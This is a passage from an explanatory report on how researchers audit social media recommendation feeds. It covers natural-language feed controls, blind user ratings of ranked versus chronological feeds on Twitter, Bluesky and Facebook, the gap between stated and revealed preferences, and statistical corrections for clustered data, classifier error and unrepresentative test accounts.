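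This is encouraging, but a tester should still have people check a sample. If the tester's model and the platform's model both classify pizza as baking, the test will miss a mistake that the user would notice at once.

### What people leave out of their instructions

Researchers have also built their own systems for shaping feeds. In these systems, they can inspect both the user's words and how the software interpreted them, which an outside auditor of Facebook can't do.

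People often leave details that matter to them out of their instructions. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one participant asked for sports scores, highlights and injury reports, and got a feed full of soccer. The feed was a reasonable response to the request, but the participant wanted American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

Popowski and colleagues tested whether an interview could fill such gaps. They recruited 400 Americans, probably in late 2025. Everyone first described a feed in their own words. Half then answered a chatbot's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in posts. The others wrote a second description after reading a short list of things to consider. A language model turned each description into a feed by filtering and rating real Bluesky posts. Participants then compared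 the top 20 posts from their two unlabeled feeds.

| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written with a list of hints | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped, but the hints made no clear difference. Participants liked 56% of the posts in feeds based on the interview and 50% in feeds based on their own first descriptions. Better instructions can therefore improve a feed even when the person and the ranking software stay the same. An auditor who tests only carefully written instructions will overestimate what ordinary users get from the control.

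Some preferences are hard to put into words. In the study by El Malki and colleagues, one participant wanted to avoid posts in which people recommended a tool. These weren't quite advertisements, and the participant struggled to define them. Another had trouble describing their sense of humour. Some participants would have preferred to point to examples, which the "Interested" and "Not interested" buttons already let people do.

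### When the words are right and the feed is wrong

In an earlier version of the interview study, 102 participants added many preferences during the interview and approved the resulting description. But they didn't clearly prefer the feed it produced, with 40% choosing it and 38% choosing the one from their own first attempt. Popowski and colleagues conclude that the software failed to turn the preferences into a suitable ranking.

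Popowski and colleagues trace much of the problem to instructions that didn't reflect which preferences mattered most. One participant had asked for positive posts that would help them enjoy life. The interview turned this into 170 words, largely about high fashion, and the request for positive posts got lost among the details. The participant preferred the feed from the original request. For the main study, the researchers had the chatbot ask how important each preference was and changed its instructions to avoid excessive detail. The results improved, but because the researchers made both changes at once, it isn't clear which helped.

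Users can also ask for something the system can't do. One of El Malki's participants wanted posts from local people and from accounts followed by people the participant already followed. The tool had no data on where users lived and couldn't suggest accounts from the participant's network, but it produced a feed anyway. To an outside auditor, the result would look the same as if the system had interpreted the request correctly but given it little weight.

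Sometimes there are too few suitable posts. A participant in the main interview study asked for *Star Wars* content and got more of it from the short description than from the detailed one. The system chose from at most 20,000 posts, and the extra requirements in the detailed description probably ruled out many that the participant would have enjoyed. A large platform has far more posts, but a narrow request in a language with few speakers could have the same problem.

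### A feed can change without looking right

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a survey and sliders instead of written instructions, which avoided the difficulty of wording them. Their software scored each post by multiplying the strength of each value in it by the user's setting for that value, then adding the results. If a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 4 − 1 = 3. The software then reordered posts from the user's For You feed on X.

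Participants saw the reordered feed beside X's version, without labels, and had to identify the one that reflected the chosen values. In March 2025, 141 people did this for single values taken from their survey answers and were right in 76.1% of trials. In July 2025, another 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one.

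Guessing alone would give 50%. If r is the share of trials in which people truly recognised their feed, and they guessed in the rest, then for one slider:

r + 0.5 × (1 − r) = 0.726, so r = 0.45

The same calculation gives 0.23 for people who changed several sliders, so by this rough measure they recognised their own settings in fewer than one trial in four. Yet the feeds had changed a great deal. Among participants who could adjust all 19 sliders, the new order was almost uncorrelated with X's order.

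Written requests with several parts may be as hard to recognise in a feed as several slider settings. A blind comparison would usefully add to the judges' counts, especially for requests about tone or values, where the share of items on a given topic means little.

### Keeping an instruction in force

None of these experiments tested how well an instruction keeps working while a commercial recommender continues to learn from what the user watches. Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, comes closer. Users write requests to see more of something or avoid it. The extension searches YouTube for matching videos and plays and likes some of them in a background tab, so that YouTube records an interest. It can also insert videos into the feed or remove them.

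Barua and colleagues gave the full version to eight people and a simpler one to seven, for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days, probably in early 2026. The simpler version sent background signals once when a user made a request, and again only if the user pressed a button. The full version checked the feed and sent more signals whenever videos matching the request fell below 6% of the previous 48 hours' viewing. It also asked users about their requests as they scrolled.

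In the full version, 49.3% of the videos matched a request to see more of something, compared with 20.3% in the simpler version. Requests to avoid something showed no significant difference, which is unsurprising because both versions themselves removed the unwanted videos.

The study doesn't test YouTube's own controls, and the inserted videos account for some of the gap, but it suggests that a request may need continual support to have a large effect. The full version sent background signals about 21 times per person, compared with six for the simpler one. People with the simpler version rarely asked for more, and one forgot that the extension existed. As a group, they revised their requests once, while users of the full version made 11.5 revisions each. On a real platform, an instruction might therefore stop working for a user after a month because the system no longer follows it, or because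 she now wants something else and hasn't said so.

### Locating a failure from outside

An auditor of Facebook sees the sentence a user enters and the posts Facebook then shows. If the user asks for fewer cooking posts but makes an exception for baking, and the baking posts disappear too, the user's wording may have been unclear, the language model may have dropped the exception, or the ranking may have given it too little weight.

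Varying the wording of an instruction can help show why a recommender fails to follow it. If "Less cooking, except bread and cakes" preserves the baking and "Fewer cooking videos, but keep the baking" doesn't, the wording matters. If every version with an exception fails but "More baking" works, the system can find baking videos and probably has trouble combining two requests. Searching the platform for baking videos shows whether it has enough of them. Each variation needs its own group of accounts, so with 20 accounts per group, testing four sentences and a group that writes nothing would take 100 accounts.

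The platform could make testing much easier by showing users how it interpreted their instructions. If Facebook replied "less cooking" to the original sentence, the user could correct it, and the auditor would know that the exception was lost before ranking began. Trattner recommends this kind of explanation for users' benefit. The reply would have to show the instruction that the ranking system receives, because a chatbot can repeat a request perfectly even if the request has no effect on the feed.

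## Asking people whether the feed shows what they want

A tester can count the cooking posts that remain after a user asks for fewer, but only the user knows whether she wanted the posts that replaced them. The tester can ask her about individual posts, though her answers may also reflect her opinion of the algorithm. Someone who distrusts X's ranking may rate a post lower if she knows the ranking chose it, and someone who enjoys her For You feed may rate such posts higher.

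Researchers avoid this bias by hiding which feed each post came from. They save the posts the ranking system would show her at a given moment, along with the posts a baseline would show her at the same moment. The baseline is usually the chronological feed of accounts she follows. They then mix the two sets, put the posts in random order and ask the same question about each one. Suppose she can answer yes (1), indifferent (0) or no (−1), and gives these answers about ten posts from each feed:

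| | Yes | Indifferent | No | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Chronological feed | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |

The ranked feed scores 0.1 higher than the other feed. Because each person rates two feeds of her own, it doesn't matter that some people say yes to almost everything. But a single answer accounts for the whole gap here, so researchers need to average the difference over hundreds of people.

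### Twitter users' ratings in February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest public test of this kind, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The extension covered the page while it worked, so nobody could read the tweets before the survey. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. People could take part up to four times, and they rated 1,730 pairs of feeds in total.

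For each tweet, Milli and colleagues asked whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it when using Twitter, offering the same three answers as in the example above. They also asked about the emotions in the tweet, the emotions it provoked and, if it was political, which side it favoured. The survey took about half an hour. It included two extra tweets with an obvious political leaning, and the researchers discarded the 15% of completed surveys in which people misjudged that leaning.

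People rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. Among political tweets, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation here measures how much people's average ratings differ from one another. If it were 0.4 points on the scale from −1 to 1, the ranked feed's overall advantage would equal one answer in every 42 tweets moving up a step, say from "indifferent" to "yes". Its disadvantage on politics would equal one answer in every 14 political tweets moving down a step.

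The overall figure slightly understates the ranking's effect, because on average 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds and so couldn't favour either. If the whole advantage came from the other 7.65 tweets, it was about 0.08 standard deviations for those, which is still small.

Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. When asked, however, people barely preferred the ranked tweets overall, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), made readers angrier (0.27) and left them feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). They made readers slightly happier too (0.12), so the ranking seems to have selected emotional tweets in general.

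The ratings don't establish that people were using Twitter against their better judgement. Twitter measured time on the whole site, while the survey covered only the first ten tweets. An average can also hide the reason someone comes back. If a ranked feed contains news of an old friend's wedding and nine dull tweets, a user may rate it below ten mildly pleasant tweets and still be very glad she opened the app. The most enthusiastic answer the survey allows is "Yes", so she may give the wedding news the same rating as a decent joke.

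The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey (53% were under 35, against 33%) and more often Democrats (56% against 43%). X has since replaced the ranking system they rated, so the numbers are out of date, but anyone who can record both feeds could use the same method on X today.

### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, these tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile.

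Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, but tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common. A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore be both calmer and more one-sided. An auditor checking only whether a feed does what its user wants would count that as a success, though someone worried about political division might not.

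Milli and colleagues reduced this problem by changing how they broke ties, which are common when people have only three answers to choose from. If a user says yes to 14 tweets, some other rule has to decide which ten she sees. When they broke ties against tweets hostile to the other side, hostile tweets became much rarer and the feed no longer tilted further towards the reader's own side. At least in this sample, people apparently rated enough tweets the same that a platform could drop some hostile ones without overriding anyone's answers.

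The main limitation is that the new feed was drawn from a pool of only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking. Some tweets appeared in both feeds, which reduced the pool to about eighteen, so the new feed could leave out only about eight, while Twitter had far more to choose from. A larger pool might have included polite tweets from opponents that people were happy to see.

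This exercise also can't show that people would prefer the new feed, because the researchers selected its tweets for their high ratings. A proper test would use a person's answers to predict which other posts she wants, show her those posts and ask her to rate them.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar approach. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests from 1 to 5, and trains a model to predict the answers. Viewers agreed 48.3% of the time when Facebook's older rules classified a video as matching their interests, and 63.2% of the time when the new model did. In a test with more than ten million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking produced 5.4% more high ratings, 6.84% fewer low ratings and 5.2% more engagement.

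Meta says retention improved as well. That is useful because the earlier evidence, in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, came from what platforms had told its authors, who knew of no clear public results. In those accounts, some survey models correlated with long-term retention and others did not, depending partly on how the question was worded.

### Young adults and the news

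People's answers about the kind of news they want may differ from their answers about a particular post. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) examined this in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, using data they collected from 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in October and December 2024.

Each participant first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them as they would on social media. Some posts came from reliable news, fact-checking or science sources, and others from unreliable, conspiracy-minded or extremely partisan ones. The participant then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. People gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources, but they didn't react to posts from those sources significantly more often.

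The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had it. Of the 38 people they could assess, they left out the four who showed no gap. The two tasks also differed in their posts, timing and instructions. The first had a countdown, which real feeds don't have, and an instruction to react instinctively, while the second gave people time and asked about an ideal. Some of the gap may come from people hurrying in the first task and thinking in the second.

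In the interviews, participants arranged posts into a feed for one of three fictional people, such as a 21-year-old conservative. Kim and colleagues hoped participants would speak more freely if they weren't defending their own tastes. The resulting feeds put trustworthy sources near the top. They resembled a feed sorted by total engagement less than random selections of the same posts did. They had about as much political variety as the engagement feed, whereas the feeds Milli and colleagues built from people's ratings had fewer posts from their political opponents.

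Asking about a fictional reader may explain that difference. Someone who would rather not read the other side's politics may still think that a young stranger should. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using fictional people may have moved participants' choices further from those they would make for their own feeds. An audit of stated preferences should therefore ask a user about her own feed, even if her answers are less idealistic.

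Four participants built feeds that resembled the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they imagined working for a social media company. The other two wanted educational, trustworthy posts but didn't know which sources were reliable. Surveys about single posts face the same difficulty. If a user wants accurate news but says she wants a false story because it looks accurate, a feed based on her answers won't give her what she asked for.

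### Three feeds on Bluesky

Ratings of single posts don't show how people experience a feed over weeks. William Brady of Northwestern University led an experiment on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the American election of November 2024. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and one was chronological. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to the small number of extreme users who post constantly. Participants answered a survey every week.

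Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the 80% figure may apply only to outrage.

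After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This is stronger evidence than a rating of isolated tweets, because each person had used the feed for weeks. But nobody had asked the participants which kind of feed they wanted, so the experiment can't show whether either feed followed their stated preferences. Bluesky's users also lean left, and they may have wanted less political argument than usual after losing an election.

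It isn't entirely clear what people enjoyed about the diversified feed. According to the university's news release, the researchers designed it partly to make toxic posts less likely and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight says the feed didn't take content into account and only made the loudest accounts less prominent. If Kellogg Insight is right, the fall in toxicity was a by-product of letting more people be heard, not something the researchers designed into the feed. That would be the more useful finding for a platform that doesn't want to judge what people post.

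The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared. Similarly, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found no significant change in the usual engagement measures on X after researchers moved hostile partisan posts down people's feeds. A platform might therefore lose little by removing posts that people say they don't want, at least for this kind of post and over a few weeks.

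### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In the best-known experiment on ranked feeds, Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed in autumn 2020. They measured time spent, political attitudes and the content people saw, but didn't ask people about individual posts. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. Their hostility towards political opponents did not change significantly.

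The ranked feed in the comparison changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped the experiment.

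A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 59, a 41% reduction. If the emergency changes had removed 24% of such posts throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would have had 59 / 0.76 = 78 without them, a 22% reduction. The changes covered only about half of the experiment, so the reduction without them would probably have been between 22% and 41%. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

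Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That fairly answers anyone who applies their findings to another platform or year, but readers couldn't learn from it that the system changed partway through the study, which they needed to know to interpret the 40.9%. Surveys face the same risk. Milli and colleagues collected each pair of feeds at the same moment, so an emergency change wouldn't have put one feed weeks ahead of the other, but it could still have meant that their later rounds tested a different system.

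### Answers that flatter the person answering

In these surveys too, people may describe themselves as they would like to be. A user might say she wants to see a long report on housing policy and not celebrity gossip, then read only the gossip. An auditor who relies on her answers would then fault the platform for showing her gossip, even though it correctly predicted what she would read.

The Twitter ratings suggest that people weren't simply giving the answers a researcher might approve of. People who wanted to seem fair-minded would presumably have asked for more tweets from their opponents and fewer attacks on them, but the feeds built from the ratings had fewer tweets from opponents and about as many attacks. Some people may still have answered to make themselves look good, since some partisans may regard such attacks as admirable.

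Another check compares people's deliberate actions with what they say about themselves. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study behind the Stanford HAI report on 715 X users. In September and October 2024, they measured how much each person cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify those values in posts. They calculated how closely the two rankings matched, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

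| What they compared with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X's ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts people liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts people reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts people replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Across both parties, posts from the accounts people followed also matched their stated values, with a correlation of 0.30. Because the stated values matched what people followed, liked and reposted, it is unlikely that they were only for show. Reposts are public and might be for show too, but X had hidden people's likes from other users a few months earlier. The ranked feed also influences whom people follow, but X's ranking ran against their values, so it is unlikely to explain why the follows matched those values.

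The figures for likes, reposts and replies are less certain than those for follows. They come from 961 reactions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8%) were replies. In a repeat of the study, the posts that X amplified conflicted with Democrats' values again (−0.20) but matched Republicans' very slightly (0.04).

Survey answers can also predict behaviour. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions that Meta asked users of a video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025: whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Answers to the third question were better predictors of whether people came back the next day than answers to the other two or engagement signals such as likes. Using predicted answers to adjust the ranking also raised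 retention in a two-week test.

Survey answers predict behaviour too well to be only for show, but this result is less helpful for deciding what people want. Someone who is trying to stop watching betting videos could truthfully answer that she is very likely to return for more. A company that picks its survey question by how well the answers predict whether people return may end up with another measure of engagement.

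### Reactions on impulse

The opposite objection is that behaviour mostly reflects impulse, as in the model of a user with two sets of preferences. Replies on X fit this account. People seem to reply to posts that clash with their values more readily than they like or repost them, and X has given predicted replies far more weight than predicted likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike, which leads X to show them more of these posts, but they say researchers still need to test this directly.

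People return more when a platform ranks by engagement, and Gauthier and colleagues also found that moving X users from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased their engagement. Long-term use of an app is harder to dismiss as impulse, because a user may reply to an insult without thinking, but over a year she has many calm moments in which she could delete the app. Habit, or having all her friends there, might still keep her from doing it.

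People's stated preferences are not always less biased than their engagement. In a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, ranking by engagement favoured posts from people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced this bias. Milli and colleagues contrast this with their own results on Twitter, where ranking by stated preference favoured the user's own political side. People may be embarrassed, on reflection, by a preference for their own race but comfortable with a preference for their own party.

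A feed may also follow other people's behaviour instead of the user's own. In the Bluesky experiment, hardly anyone interacted with toxic or highly emotional posts, and small groups produced most of the reactions to them. A ranking that promotes whatever gets reactions can therefore fill a user's feed with such posts even if she never interacts with them. Her answers might then agree perfectly with her own behaviour, while the feed matches neither. An auditor can check for this by comparing a user's answers with her own likes and viewing before comparing them with the feed.

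### Telling impulse from aspiration

More surveys like the one on Twitter won't settle whether people's answers or their behaviour is closer to what they want, because both explanations predict a gap between the two. Researchers need experiments in which the explanations predict different results, and three such experiments are possible with current tools.

| Experiment | If answers are aspirational | If behaviour is impulsive |
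|---|---|---|
| Half of the participants know that their answers will determine their own feed for a month | They ask for fewer worthy posts than the other half | Both halves give similar answers |
| The app waits ten seconds before playing each video | People choose much the same mix of videos | The mix moves closer to what they said they wanted |
| People use one feed based on their answers and one based on their behaviour, for a month each, then choose which to keep | Most keep the feed based on behaviour | Most keep the feed based on answers, even if they spend less time on it |

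The first experiment discourages people from giving answers that merely make them look good by telling them that their answers will change their feeds. A user who claims to love reports on housing policy will get a month of them, so she has a reason to be honest. The researchers would have to actually change the feed, since participants who suspected a trick would have no reason to answer differently.

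In the second, the wait will probably reduce all viewing, so the researchers should compare each kind of video's share of viewing rather than the total. If betting videos fall from 10% to 4% of what people watch, and those people had said they wanted less betting, their quick choices were probably impulsive. If the shares stay the same, people may want the betting videos more than they admit.

The third comes closest to the decision that matters to a user. The researchers would need to vary which feed comes first and hide how each one works, for the same reason they hide where a tweet came from. They should also check again after three months, because someone might choose the worthier feed in front of a researcher and later switch back. Researchers could run this experiment on Bluesky without asking the company for permission.

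## Checking whether an audit's conclusion holds

Researchers can run an audit carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion, whether they count cooking videos or ask people which feed they prefer. Readers can catch many of these mistakes from the published paper alone.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers count independent observations? | They compared a few accounts but based their certainty on hundreds of videos |
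| Does the result survive another reasonable measure? | They report one measure and don't say when they chose it |
| Did the classifier make the same mistakes in both feeds? | They checked it only on videos from elsewhere |
| Did they label a random sample? | They picked which items to label and then report the raw percentage |
| Do the accounts or volunteers resemble ordinary users? | They describe the results as what "users" see |
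| Did the platform stay the same? | The groups ran at different times, or every feed shifted on the same day |
| Did the platform recognise the test accounts? | It banned more accounts in one group, or its records lack their actions |
| Would a user notice the effect? | They give a significance level but not the topic shares |
| Could they have missed an effect? | They report "no effect" without saying how large an effect they could have found |

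### Counting accounts instead of videos

In the TikTok cooking test, 122 of 400 videos were about cooking for the accounts that watched the topic, against 64 of 400 for the accounts that skipped it. To check whether chance could explain the gap, Kaplan and colleagues treated every video as an independent draw. The two groups together received 186 cooking videos out of 800, or 23.25%, so:

z = (0.305 − 0.160) / √(0.2325 × 0.7675 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 4.9

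Here z is the gap divided by the typical size of a gap due to chance. At the 99% level that Kaplan and colleagues used, a gap is significant if z is above about 2.6, and z for this gap is well above that.

But each group of 400 videos came from only two accounts, and the 200 videos in one account's feed are not independent. If a clone happens to get several cooking videos early on and watches them, TikTok may send it more. Statisticians describe this with a within-account correlation, which is 0 if videos from the same account are no more alike than videos from different accounts in the group, and 1 if they are all the same. It multiplies the variance, which is the square of the typical chance gap, by

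1 + (videos per account − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.05, this is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The typical chance gap is then √10.95 ≈ 3.3 times larger, so z falls from 4.9 to 1.5. The correlations in the table are illustrative, since nobody knows the true value for these accounts.

| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | z, watching against skipping | z, skipping against pressing | z, watching against pressing |
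|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

With a correlation of just 0.013, the gap between watching and skipping would no longer be significant at the 99% level. Even the adjusted figures suggest more certainty than so few accounts can support. Four accounts can be divided into two labelled pairs in six ways, so the two accounts that pressed "Not interested" would have the two lowest counts one time in six by chance alone.

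The fifteen main runs are stronger evidence because each used new accounts. The button clearly beat skipping in ten of them, and skipping never clearly beat the button. Correlation within a feed can produce a false gap, but that gap is as likely to favour skipping as the button. If the two worked equally well, ten clear gaps would all point the same way only about one time in 500, however strong the correlation. The runs can't show that the button still works the same way on TikTok today.

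The relapse results are less certain because each compares a single account with a single partner. With a correlation of 0.05, about 22% of runs, or three of fifteen, would show a relapse by chance. The eleven relapses after skipping are far more than that, but the five after "Not interested" are close enough to three that some may be false positives. With a correlation of 0.01, only about one of the fifteen runs would show a relapse by chance.

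An audit can find a gap that disappears when repeated measurements of the same account are combined. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, April 2026) tested whether TikTok was suppressing one side in each of three political disputes. The study recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations. When it compared the pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian sides using every hourly count, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. When it used one figure per account, the probability was 0.81, which is no evidence of a gap.

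A video's view count changes little from one hour to the next, and the correlation between hourly counts of the same video was 0.98. The 173,050 hourly counts on the three topics therefore held about as much information as 960 independent ones, and the videos came from only a few dozen accounts. Ibrahim and Girmay also shuffled the political labels between accounts 3,000 times, which removed any real difference between the sides. The test on hourly counts still found a significant gap 95% of the time, while the test on accounts found one about 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%. Auditors of "Not interested" could run the same check by shuffling the labels for which accounts pressed the button, provided they have more than four accounts.

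### Trying another measure

Ibrahim and Girmay listed 24 defensible ways to analyse their data. Nineteen gave significant results, but not all in the same direction. The researchers had committed to the account-level analysis before running any tests, so they couldn't choose the result they preferred.

When Mosnar and colleagues compared TikTok feeds by the proportion of hashtags that two videos shared, American accounts were 25–38% alike, and accounts in other countries were mostly about a tenth as similar. When one shared hashtag was enough to count two videos as a match, the figures were 80–90% for the American accounts and around 65% for the others. Location mattered by both measures, but its effect looks much larger by the first.

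Comparisons over time need the same measure at both dates. Mosnar and colleagues concluded that TikTok's recommendations had become much more diverse by comparing two figures that appear to measure different things. The feeds of accounts that behaved identically were 35% alike in the 2021 tests and 10% alike in 2025. The 2021 figure appears to be the share of posts that both accounts received, whereas the 2025 figure compares the hashtags of every video in one feed with those of every video in the other. By the 2025 measure, even the videos within a single account's feed were only about 20% alike, so the fall from 35% to 10% is weak evidence that TikTok's recommendations changed.

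### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Kaplan and colleagues used ChatGPT to decide which videos were about cooking. Its recall is the share of cooking videos it finds, and its false positive rate is the share of other videos it wrongly labels as cooking. Both affect the share an auditor observes:

Observed share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

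True share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Compared with human judges, ChatGPT had a recall of 0.791 for cooking. The paper doesn't give a false positive rate, but its other accuracy figures imply one of about 0.9%. For the accounts that watched cooking videos, the correction is:

(0.305 − 0.009) / (0.791 − 0.009) = 0.38

| What the accounts did | Observed share | Corrected share |
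|---|---|---|
| Watched cooking videos | 30.5% | 38% |
| Skipped them | 16% | 19% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% | 5% |

TikTok was therefore probably showing the accounts more cooking than the paper reports, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge. But the correction barely changes the relative reductions. Compared with watching, pressing the button cut cooking by 87% instead of 84%, and skipping cut it by 49% instead of 48%. Recall doesn't affect this comparison because both corrected shares have the same denominator.

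The false positive rate doesn't cancel out, and it is uncertain. The published figures are consistent with ChatGPT wrongly labelling two of 228 videos in a sample, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, the button's effect would be larger, because more of the few videos in the feed still labelled as cooking would not be about cooking. False positives matter most for rare topics. Only three of the 200 videos shown to an account with no interest in betting were labelled as betting, and by the same reasoning one of those labels was probably wrong.

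The more serious risk is that recall differed between the feeds. ChatGPT read text about each video, including a list of related terms that TikTok generates. If TikTok uses the same terms to decide what to withhold after someone presses "Not interested", the cooking videos that remain will be those whose text doesn't mention cooking, and ChatGPT will miss them too. If its recall were 0.4 for the accounts that pressed the button, the true share of cooking videos in their feeds would be about 10%, and the reduction would be 74%.

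To check this, a tester would have people watch a random sample of videos from each group's feed. Kaplan and colleagues took many of their validation videos from keyword searches, which tend to return videos whose text names the topic, so recall in a real feed may be lower.

### Labelling a random sample

Mozilla's research assistants judged 22% of the pairs of YouTube videos they labelled to be bad recommendations. That doesn't mean 22% of YouTube's recommendations were bad, because software had picked most of those pairs to help train and calibrate a classifier.

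A tester who knows how the software chose the pairs can correct for it. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pairs look similar to the software and 9,500 don't. Assistants label 100 of each and find 40 bad pairs in the first group and one in the second. The raw figure is 41 out of 200, or 20.5%. Giving each group its real size yields

(500 × 0.40 + 9,500 × 0.01) / 10,000 = 2.95%

Mozilla also pooled pairs from all its volunteers, so those who contributed the most pairs could have dominated the result. To check this, it recalculated the rates by rejected video and by participant, and found no meaningful differences.

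### Test accounts that behave unlike people

The researcher chooses how many accounts a test account follows and how far it scrolls, and these choices can change the audit's result. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, measured this effect by simulating Twitter. They trained a model on feeds that volunteers donated to predict likes and retweets, then generated ranked and chronological feeds for 6,363 accounts from a database of French political Twitter.

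An audit would understate how much ranking changes ordinary users' feeds if its test accounts followed far fewer people than those users do. Three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, while the test accounts in one earlier audit followed fewer than 60. For accounts that followed between 10 and 100 others, the typical post in Twitter's ranked feed was two hours older than in the chronological feed. With realistic numbers of follows, the gap was 3.7 hours, because the ranking had more posts to choose from.

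Short sessions can exaggerate the difference between feeds. The ranked feed had 40% less variety of authors than the chronological one in the first ten posts, but only 30% less over sessions of realistic length. The Twitter ratings by Milli and colleagues covered only the first ten posts of each feed, so the differences they found might have been smaller further down.

Averages can also hide differences between users. In the simulation, ranking by engagement mostly favoured politicians whom each user already agreed with. Far-left users, for example, saw 42% more posts from communist members of parliament and 31% fewer from the centrist governing party. Across all users, however, the ranking showed 70% more posts from far-right members, which on its own looks like a bias towards the right. The simulation is an example of how an audit's design can change its conclusion. It left out posts from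 strangers and most kinds of engagement, so it can't establish what Twitter did.

AI agents may make test accounts more realistic. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large test of this kind on a live platform, with 1,120 accounts run on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 descriptions of a person, based on American census and political survey data. It read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The researchers gave X a different age, gender or location for some accounts with the same description, to test how X responded to each detail while the instructions for how to behave stayed the same.

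These details had almost no effect when averaged over all 14 descriptions. But individual descriptions showed about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, and those effects went in different directions. Similarly, a "Not interested" button could work well for one kind of user and badly for another, and an audit that reported only the average would miss the difference.

Morosini and colleagues argue that any bias in how the language model imitates people cancels out when they compare accounts with the same description. This argument is reasonable for testing whether X responds to a stated age, but it doesn't help estimate how much betting content a real 25-year-old sees, because the model may not behave much like one.

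### Volunteers who differ from other users

Volunteers may use the controls more persistently than most users. Suppose "Not interested" reduces recommendations on a topic by 60% for people who press it every time and by 10% for everyone else. If half of the volunteers but only one in twenty ordinary users press it every time, the average reduction is 35% for volunteers and 12.5% for ordinary users.

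Random assignment, as in Mozilla's experiment, makes the groups of volunteers comparable with each other but not typical of YouTube's users. Weighting volunteers by age and gender won't help much if the effect depends on how persistently people press the button. A researcher could instead report the effect separately for people who press it rarely and people who press it often, then survey ordinary users to estimate how common each group is. This is still imperfect, because people who press it often may differ in other ways too.

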